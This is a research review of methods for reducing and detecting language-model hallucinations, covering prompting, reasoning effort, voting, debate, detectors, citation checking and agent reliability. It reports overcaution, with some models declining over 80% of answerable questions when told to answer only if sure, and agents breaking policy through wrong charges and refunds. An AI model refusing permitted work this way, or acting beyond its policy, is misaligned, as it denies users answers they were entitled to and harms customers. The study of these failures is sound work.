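| Method | Steps | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Cautionary prompt | Add an instruction such as "answer only if you are sure" | 1 |
| Reasoning | The model writes out intermediate steps, then answers | 1, with hundreds or thousands of extra tokens |
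| Majority voting (self-consistency) | Ask N times with some randomness, then take the most common answer | N |
| Best-of-N | Ask N times, then have the model pick its best answer | 9 for eight answers |
| Self-Refine | Draft, criticise, rewrite, and repeat the last two steps | 7 for three rounds |
| Chain-of-verification | Draft, write questions that test the draft, answer them, revise | 3, plus 1 per question if answered separately |
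| Debate | Several copies answer, read each other's answers and revise, then vote | 9 for three copies and two rounds of revision |

### Instructions to be careful

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues planted invented details in clinical prompts and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on one. A cautionary prompt lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44% of cases. For GPT-4o, the best-performing model, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, made no significant difference. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current rates may be lower.

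An explicit instruction to abstain can have a larger effect. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), this instruction cut the hallucination rate of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from 30–50% of items to zero, but both models also declined about 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction less consistently, so it still hallucinated on 6% of items, mostly when the evidence it was given conflicted.

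Better instruction-following can also make a model too cautious. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, told models to answer only when sure. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two. But other models did worse without it. Qwen3 8B gave wrong answers to more than 90% of SimpleQA questions, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to more than 70%.

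Prompting has less effect when the model writes something. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared encyclopedia articles that gpt-5-mini wrote with an ordinary prompt and with one meant to improve calibration. The share of checkable claims that were true was 94.7% with the ordinary prompt and 94.5% with the calibration prompt.

### Prompts that ask for citations

Some instructions increase hallucinations. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave 144 academic questions to four models without search and asked for a paragraph with references. They used five prompts: a basic one, one that limited the publication years, one that asked for a literature survey, one that told the model not to claim access to its training documents, and one that combined all three constraints. A program looked up the 17,443 citations in two scholarly databases.

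| Share of citations found to exist | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Limited publication years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Literature survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| No claims about training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| All three constraints | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The program left between 36% and 61% of the other citations unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real. They could not determine whether the other 15 were real.

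The date limits worsened the results most. Every date range ended in 2025, so the models had to cite recent papers, which they had the least information about. They nearly always gave a year within the range, so a program that checked only dates and format would have accepted most of the fake references.

These models were already old when the study came out in March 2026. Queen and Zou found that newer models rarely fabricate citations in short literature reviews, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to current models. The effect of date limits may persist in newer models, since every model's training data contains little about papers published near or after its cutoff.

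### Reasoning before answering

Researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning in models that let them switch it on and off. Zhao, Hooi and Ng made this comparison on SimpleQA and on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died). The models had no search tool. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with a small amount of it.

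| | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA error rate | FRAMES accuracy | FRAMES error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 14.6% → 64.9% | 10.4% → 15.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 22.0% → 47.1% | 61.9% → 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 16.9% → 32.8% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 8.3% → 17.0% | 64.3% → 37.4% |

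GPT-5 benefited most from reasoning. Its error rate on FRAMES rose only because, without reasoning, it had declined to answer 75% of the questions. The share of its attempted answers that were wrong fell from about 42% to 19%. With reasoning, Gemini mostly answered more SimpleQA questions, and nearly 70% of its attempts were wrong with or without it.

Reasoning helps with simple factual questions, which is surprising because they have no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons. First, the extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. More than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse. Second, a model often recalls related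 facts while reasoning, and these make the right answer easier to reach.

The second mechanism can also cause errors, because the model may invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each reasoning text and found that invented ones made a wrong final answer substantially more likely. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tested models with only 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and found that reasoning corrected wrong answers on about 12% of trivia questions but made right answers wrong on 5% to 6%.

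Prompting a model to reason has become less useful now that developers train models to do it. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that asking models already trained for reasoning to think step by step helps them only marginally. Adding worked examples from the dataset, once a standard technique, significantly lowers their scores.

### More reasoning effort

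Zhao, Hooi and Ng also varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models. Beyond a modest amount, more reasoning seldom improved accuracy consistently. When GPT-5 mini's average reasoning on SimpleQA grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, its error rate rose by more than 15 percentage points. GPT-5's error rate rose by 9 points, while Grok-3 mini's fell by 4.4.

Most of these changes came from the models abstaining more or less often. At high effort, 95% of the new SimpleQA errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. When Grok-3 mini avoided an error at high effort, 93% of the time it did so by abstaining rather than by answering correctly.

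In one example, gpt-oss-20b abstained at low reasoning effort when asked what year a researcher had received an honour. At higher effort, its reasoning began with "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details and then described the year as "fairly sure". It gave 2005 as the answer, which was wrong.

Results for somewhat newer models are mixed too. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about small simulated worlds, so a program could determine every correct answer. In the grid-based worlds, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate was 5.9% without reasoning and 6.4% with a medium amount. Reasoning lowered the error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about what was directly visible, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about cause and effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.

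Other tests of reasoning effort found no consistent benefit. Raising gpt-5-mini's effort from minimal to low made its encyclopedia articles slightly less accurate in all four of *LLMpedia*'s comparisons, and Fan and colleagues saw no consistent gain from extra effort on legal questions. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about invented terms, reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low.

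Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 58 sources in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found no matched comparison in which an intervention improved a model's reasoning but made it less reliable on facts. It is therefore hard to say that better reasoning itself harms factual accuracy. Developers can choose a reasoning setting by testing settings on the kinds of questions the model will be asked and counting abstentions separately.

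### Majority voting

Voting reduces errors more consistently than longer reasoning does, but again mostly by making models abstain more often. Zhao, Hooi and Ng sampled up to 15 answers per question from five models. Every model's error rate fell, by 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, while accuracy barely changed for most models. Voting can produce abstentions because "I don't know" counts as an answer. Of the SimpleQA errors that voting removed for GPT-5 mini, 74% became abstentions and 26% became correct answers.

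Voting can help more in mathematics, where correct attempts tend to reach the same result by different routes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested voting on 100 school problems. With five samples, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, but Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 78% to 74.3%. These scores are oddly low for such strong models on school mathematics. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, or the program that extracted the final number, may have caused some of the errors, so the study is weak evidence about either model.

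### Checking a draft

Chain-of-verification has a model check its draft answer by answering narrower questions, which can be easier than the original one. For example, a model might wrongly list a scientist among people born in Vienna but answer correctly when asked where she was born. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models answered these narrower questions more accurately than the original request. Hiding the draft while the model answered them helped stop it from copying its own mistakes.

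The method produced substantial gains but did not eliminate hallucinations. With ten verification questions, each answered separately, it takes 13 model calls in total. These results are old, and they don't show how much the method would improve a current model that already reasons before answering.

A fair test of self-checking also has to control for computation, because using the same amount to generate more samples might help just as much. Mirzaei compared seven methods with majority voting, using the same number of tokens for each. The tests covered models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting. Ten results were reliably worse, all from methods in which the model inspected its own output, but only two of these remained so under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

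Letting the model choose among its own answers was less of a disadvantage for the larger model. With the same eight samples, voting (taking the most common answer) beat the 1.5-billion-parameter model's choice by 8.0 and 11.3 percentage points on the two benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gaps were only 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. At that size, the rewriting methods, Self-Refine and a similar one that forces the model to reflect and retry, still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting.

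Much larger models may check themselves better, and mathematics is a different task from recalling facts. Training can also improve self-checking. Mirzaei cites earlier work in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained to verify its answers beat majority voting.

### Debate

Debate includes a vote at the end, so comparing it with a single answer can't show whether the discussion helped. *Debate or Vote* (2025) tested the effects of voting and discussion separately and found that voting accounted for most of the gains usually attributed to debate. Across the paper's tests, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 72.1% accuracy with one answer and 76.9% with a simple majority vote.

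Later comparisons are no more favourable to debate. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting only slightly under the same budget. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B answered 60.7% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions correctly with debate, but 66.7% when each copy revised its answer alone. Both methods did better than a single unrevised answer. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), accuracy fell with additional rounds of discussion.

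Most of this evidence comes from copies of one small model, so it provides little information about debates between different, stronger models. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* describes earlier work that found debate helps most when the first answers are wrong in different ways. Copies of the same model are likely to share many mistakes.

### When the check shares the error

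Taking a majority vote over several samples favours the answer a model already gives most often, whether or not it is right. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and a model gives the right one 70% of the time. A majority vote over five independent samples is right about 84% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to about 32%, and more samples lower it further.

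A model can repeat a false claim learned in training in nearly every sample, which makes the claim look confirmed. Disagreement between samples is more informative than agreement. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, the variation was a sign that it was guessing. Three identical dates could still have been wrong.

Self-criticism has the same weakness, because the model has to detect an error using the same knowledge that produced it. Reflexion, one of the methods Mirzaei tested, prompts the model to check its answer and retries only if the model marks it wrong. The smallest model marked all its answers correct, so it never retried.

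Zhao, Hooi and Ng describe the limit mathematically. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and the trained model contains I bits of information about which one is right. Reasoning, voting and debate can use that information but can't add to it. For any such method, the chance of failing to give the right answer is at least

1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m.

For a birthday the model knows nothing about, m is 365 and I is 0, so the method must fail at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since blind guessing fails 99.7% of the time. Abstaining counts as a failure here, but it is the only way to avoid giving mostly false answers. The bound matters much less when the model has learned the fact but has trouble recalling it, which may be why a little reasoning helped GPT-5 so much.

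Longer reasoning can help when a model can also search for new information. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions with hard-to-find answers, varying its reasoning effort with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered the error rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points.

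## Can wrong answers be detected and stopped before the user sees them?

Developers can catch many wrong answers automatically, but general-purpose detectors also flag good answers, and they tend to miss errors that a model repeats with confidence. A narrower check, in which software looks up whether a cited work exists, works much better and catches nearly all invented citations if the database is complete.

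### What a detector costs the user

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong answers but mistakenly flags 10% of the good ones. It flags 135 answers, of which 40 (30%) are wrong and 95 are good. The other 865 answers reach the user, and 10 of them are wrong. The error rate among the answers the user sees falls from 5% to 1.2%.

If the system withholds every flagged answer, the user loses 95 good answers to avoid 40 bad ones. If a person reviews the flagged answers instead, they check about 3.4 answers for each error they find. Without the detector, they would check 20 answers per error, but by reviewing every answer they would also find the ten errors the detector missed.

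The same detector gives very different results if the model makes more or fewer mistakes.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Share of remaining answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 310 | 77% | 8.7% |

As models make fewer errors, a larger share of a detector's flags are false alarms. With 10 errors per 1,000 answers, a reviewer sees about 12 false alarms for each real error and may stop reading the flagged answers carefully.

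Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The detector in the example would score roughly 0.93, assuming the suspicion scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Few of the detectors below score that high.

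### Comparing several answers

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a detector with four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with some randomness.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
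3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. If p is a group's share of the answers, the semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups.
4. Flag the question if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. If seven share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, the entropy is 0.80. Ten answers with different meanings have an entropy of 2.30. When Llama 2 was asked what the protein STARD10 does, its answers ranged from cell movement to lipid metabolism, so the method correctly flagged the question. It also wrongly flagged a question about when BSkyB launched its digital service, because some answers gave the full date and others only the year.

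Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. The models tested are now old. Farquhar and colleagues warned that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

That weakness is serious in more recent tests. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested detectors at the bank BNY on seven datasets. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, little or no better than chance. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, so the entropy was zero, the same as for a confident correct answer.

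The way Pawar and colleagues grouped answers may explain part of this result. They compared embeddings rather than testing whether answers implied each other, and two financial summaries that differ in only one figure can have very similar embeddings. On financial summaries, the standard version scored 0.49, while a version that measured degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups scored 0.75. The improvement was similar for reading handwritten cheques but much smaller on the other five datasets.

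Another signal is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. A method that combines these probabilities across the sampled answers scored between 0.56 and 0.81 with GPT-5.4. But among wrong answers that all had the same meaning, 21% to 56% showed less uncertainty than the typical good answer, depending on the dataset. No method was best in every test, and each dataset had at most 200 questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

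### Reading the model's internal activity

Generating ten answers to check one takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposed a method that takes less, using a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity in a single pass. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them.

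They first had models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to label each name, date or other detail as supported or unsupported. The probe learned to predict these labels from h, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Its suspicion score is

σ(w · h + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring token in a name or date sets the score for the whole detail. This calculation adds almost nothing to the cost of writing the answer.

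On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also made small changes to the model scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, the better probe caught 72% of unsupported ones and semantic entropy caught 39%. The probe did almost as well on medical questions, which were not in its training data.

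These rates apply to individual details. A probe that wrongly flags 10% of correct details has an 88% chance of flagging at least one in an answer that contains 20, assuming false alarms are independent. Such a probe is therefore better suited to highlighting doubtful words than to blocking whole answers. Obeso and colleagues also tried blocking on the short questions in SimpleQA, replacing an answer with "I don't know" when any token's score was too high. To reduce errors meaningfully, they had to lose about half of the correct answers, which they considered impractical.

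A probe for invented details can also miss false statements about real people or things. For example, if a model credits a real novel to the wrong real author, neither name is invented. The probes sometimes flagged broader claims of this kind, although Obeso and colleagues did not design them to.

Later work has tried to make probes more accurate or more widely usable. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network and reports significantly better detection. *Grounding Probes* (2026) has a second model read the answer and applies the probe to that model's activity. This allows checks on answers from closed models, whose internal activity outsiders can't see. But the probe's training and test examples follow the same labelling conventions, so a good score could partly reflect those conventions.

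### Weaker results under better tests

Several re-evaluations have found that published scores overstated how well detectors work. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined the common practice of judging whether an answer is correct using ROUGE, which measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. A long correct answer can have little overlap with a short reference, so ROUGE may mark it as a hallucination. A detector that simply flags long answers then appears to work well.

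The paper regraded the answers with a model judge, which agreed much better with human graders. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. Its AUROC for Mistral 7B on one question set fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score, but perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. Semantic entropy was more stable. Its average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral and rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B.

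Even with the better grading, answer length detected wrong answers nearly as well as semantic entropy, because wrong answers tended to be longer. In tests where the models first saw five example answers, the average length of the sampled answers scored 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A developer would gain little from using semantic entropy, the more complicated method, on these questions, although length may be less informative for other models or tasks.

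Some test sets also make hallucinations too easy to recognise. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which show the model both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of those four, a program that only compared the wording of the answers scored 0.98 without any access to the model. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 on that dataset, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

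Two supervised probes, which learn from labelled examples, still reached 0.91 on HaluBench, one of the two datasets with freely written answers. The wording comparison scored 0.77 there, so wording may explain part of that result too. The other dataset, RAGTruth, tests whether answers stay within retrieved documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method was near chance on it, at 0.43 to 0.57. Their results table contradicts this by listing one method at 0.78, but both probes that did well on HaluBench scored below 0.5 on RAGTruth.

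*Grounding Probes* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about detection on RAGTruth than Hussain and Kantarcioglu do. They used only 500 examples from it, which may have been too few to train a good probe. Another 2026 paper, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, supports their broader point. In that paper, a direction in the model's internal activity separated prepared pairs of right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.943, but it scored 0.477 on text the model had generated itself.

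Detectors may also get credit for flagging answers that already warn the user. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 14 detectors on two models and separated confident errors from answers where the model said it was unsure. The detectors flagged the unsure answers more often than the confident errors. *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations, so the detector scores it reports may be somewhat inflated for the same reason.

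Kim and colleagues then tested the confident errors by rephrasing each question, changing the instructions and varying the randomness. If any version produced the right answer, the model had the knowledge but used it inconsistently. If none did, they called the error a confabulation. (Farquhar and colleagues use the word for almost the opposite, an answer that varies arbitrarily.) Persistent errors were hard to detect from the model's output, and its internal activity was more informative. This is a reason to keep developing probes despite their uneven results, especially as newer models abstain more and a larger share of their remaining errors are confident.

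### Deleting claims to meet an error target

Developers usually have to choose a detector's threshold by trial and error, but conformal filtering sets it from a target error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into claims, score each claim's reliability and delete those that score below the threshold. One way to score a claim is to generate five more answers and count how many repeat it.

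To set the threshold, people first label the claims in a calibration set of answers as true or false. Suppose one answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim that scored 2 is false. The answer's safe threshold is 3, because every claim that scores at least 3 is true. Filtering at 3 also deletes the true claim that scored 1.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 answers and the developer wants at most 10% of filtered answers to contain a false claim. The developer sorts the 99 safe thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. If the next question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the chosen threshold. When it is, the filtered answer contains no false claims. In general, for n calibration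 answers and an error target of α, the developer uses the threshold in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The guarantee holds for any language model and any method of scoring claims, but it has important limits:

- **Future questions must resemble the calibration set.** The ranking argument fails if a developer calibrates on questions about famous people and users then ask about obscure ones.
- **The guarantee is an average.** A system that is error-free on the easy half of the questions and has errors in 20% of the hard half meets a 10% target. Users with hard questions get twice the promised error rate.
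- **An empty answer counts as correct.** A poor scoring method can meet the target by deleting nearly everything.
- **Strict targets need many labelled examples.** A target of one faulty answer in 1,000 requires at least 999 calibration answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, but the filter deleted about half of all claims. On questions from Google searches, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter deleted a quarter of the claims. Mathematics answers improved by a similar amount, and the filter deleted only about 10% of their claims.

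One biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore lost its account of his politics and historical work, leaving only his nationality, occupation, region of origin, and years of birth and death. This is safer but much less useful, and one biography in five still contained an error at this level of deletion. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes would probably need less text deleted to meet the same target.

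Each calibration set also had only about 25 answers, and the share of correct answers varied between sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A developer who calibrates only once could therefore miss the target by that much without knowing it.

Deleting claims causes another problem in reasoning, because a later step may depend on one that the filter removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining claims to make sense together as well as be true.

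### Checking claims against sources

A second model can check each claim in an answer against outside sources, as HalluHard's judge does. This can catch an error that the first model repeats every time, if the second model finds a good source and reads it correctly.

Obeso and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, the checker they had used to label their training data. They inserted 904 factual errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and the checker found 80.6% of them. It also flagged 15.8% of the details they had left unchanged. If those rates applied to the 1,000 answers in the opening example, the checker would flag about 190, of which only 40 would be wrong. Claude 4 Sonnet is from 2025, so current models may do better.

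Inserted errors can also be easier to find than a model's own mistakes. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a check that needs less computation and compares the embeddings of an answer and its source. The check raised no false alarms when the errors were made by swapping answers between questions, but it wrongly flagged every faithful answer when the hallucinations were written by ChatGPT. Most of those hallucinations were subtle, such as overstating a finding or crediting a statement to the wrong person, so they stayed close to the source in vocabulary and subject.

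Details that the source never mentions are difficult to check for a different reason. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduces a test in which a checker must label 3,396 claims about court decisions as supported, refuted or not found. The "not found" claims include plausible additions, such as the length of a defendant's sentence when the decision doesn't give it. Nothing in the text contradicts such a claim, so the checker has to read the whole decision to confirm that the detail is missing.

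### Looking up citations

Checking whether a citation exists is easier because an ordinary program can do much of the checking. The program uses an identifier such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) to fetch the publication's record from a registry, then compares the title, first author and year with those in the citation.

Academic search tools can prevent invented citations with a similar check before the user sees the answer. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes a typical design. The tool retrieves real papers and labels each one, and the model cites them by label. A script then checks that every label in the draft belongs to a retrieved paper. If one doesn't, the model must rewrite the answer. The script applies the same rule every time, whereas a model may not follow an instruction to cite only the retrieved papers.

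Tay ran 100 references through a citation checker, 50 from each of two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. The checker matched 93 with high confidence, including 14 with minor errors such as the wrong year, and flagged 7 as suspicious. All 7 were real works with faulty records, such as a missing DOI or the title of a different version. The test was small and informal, but it supports the claim that these tools rarely invent references. It can't show how many fake references the checker would catch, because the sample contained none.

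Legal citations are harder to check because no free database contains every US court decision. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test from 1,300 legal excerpts. Most came from briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these. They tested GPT-5 as an agent that could search the web and the free database CourtListener. The table shows the share of errors it caught, as reported first on a Princeton blog and later in the paper.

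| Type of error | What the checker needs | Caught, blog | Caught, paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | Database lookup | 100% | Over 80% |
| Citation belongs to a different case | Database lookup | 97.1% | Over 80% |
| Wrong page number | Text with official page numbers | 18.2% | 52.8% |
| Altered quotation | Text of the decision | 82.6% | 95.2% |
| Case doesn't support the claim | Text and legal judgement | 84.0% | 83.2% |

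Page numbers were hardest largely because free databases often omit them. Better access to court records would help here more than a better model.

GPT-5 caught 84.4% of errors across all types, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.8, caught 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. A law clerk who will check every flag might prefer GPT-5, but both systems produced far too many false alarms for a court to return flagged filings automatically. If errors are less common in real filings than in this test, a larger share of the flags would be false.

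A missing database record doesn't prove that a case is invented. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the others through further searches.

This extra searching takes time. GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the typical excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, and reaching this limit caused more than a third of the missed errors they analysed.

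Even with a complete database, a lookup shows only that a source exists, not that it supports the claim. A lookup would therefore have missed most of the hallucinated claims that Claude Opus 4.5 made with web search on HalluHard's research questions.

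## Do the gains hold for agents that act over many steps?

The gains hold only partly for agents. Agents complete much longer tasks than they did in 2025, but they still often fail at tasks they have completed before, and their consistency has improved slowly. The largest measured gains in reliability come from letting ordinary software decide the order of the steps, which leaves the model less to keep track of.

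### How small error rates add up

An agent that changes a hotel booking has to find the right guest, read the policy, check for a free room, calculate the fee and update the record. If it misreads the date at the start, it may carry out the remaining steps correctly and still book the wrong night.

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time, and at 99.99%, 99% of the time. An error rate that would be excellent for a chatbot's answers can therefore be far too high for an agent.

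Real agents depart from this formula in two ways. First, they can repair mistakes. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors before they do harm. Then 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the agent completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Some actions, such as sending a payment, are also hard to reverse.

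Second, failures cluster in hard tasks. An agent with an average success rate of 37% might always complete the same 37% of its tasks and never complete the rest. An agent that fails at random could have the same average but would be very different to work with.

### Succeeding every time

Researchers can tell whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks by giving it each task k times. The measure pass^k counts a task as passed only if all k attempts succeed, while pass@k requires only one success. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of single attempts and k is 8. If its failures are random, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the same tenth of tasks always fails, pass^8 is 90%. The second kind of agent is easier to use safely, because its operator can find the failing tasks in testing and give them to people.

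In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 507 simulated business tasks 20 times per model. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows a written policy and changes records in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and car insurance. A program then checks the database and fails the attempt if a required change is missing or wrong, or if the agent changed anything else.

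| Model | Success on single attempts | Tasks passed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude leads Kimi by 9 percentage points on single attempts but by 30 on the strict measure, so a company that compared only average scores would miss most of the difference.

Claude's failures are heavily concentrated in certain tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would pass all 20 attempts on only about 0.03% of tasks. On the tasks it didn't always pass, it succeeded on about 36% of attempts.

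Single-attempt success has risen across generations, from 19.3% for o3-pro to 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 66.5% for Claude Opus 5. But newer models don't always do better. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3%, while the older GPT-5.4 scored 65.4%.

Other tests with repeated runs also show large gaps. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents failed to get any of the 18 tasks in one category right on all three attempts.

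### Two years of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to AI agents. It was first released in February 2026, and a later revision corrected the description of one consistency measure. The revised version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

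The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline customer service tasks. The researchers left out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. They divided reliability into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times under the same conditions | Low results from run to run, even for the newest models |
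| Robustness | Make tools fail, change data formats and reword instructions | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after it finishes | Better calibration, but mixed results at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | Have a model judge look for broken rules and rate the harm | Fewer violations by the newest models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

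Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

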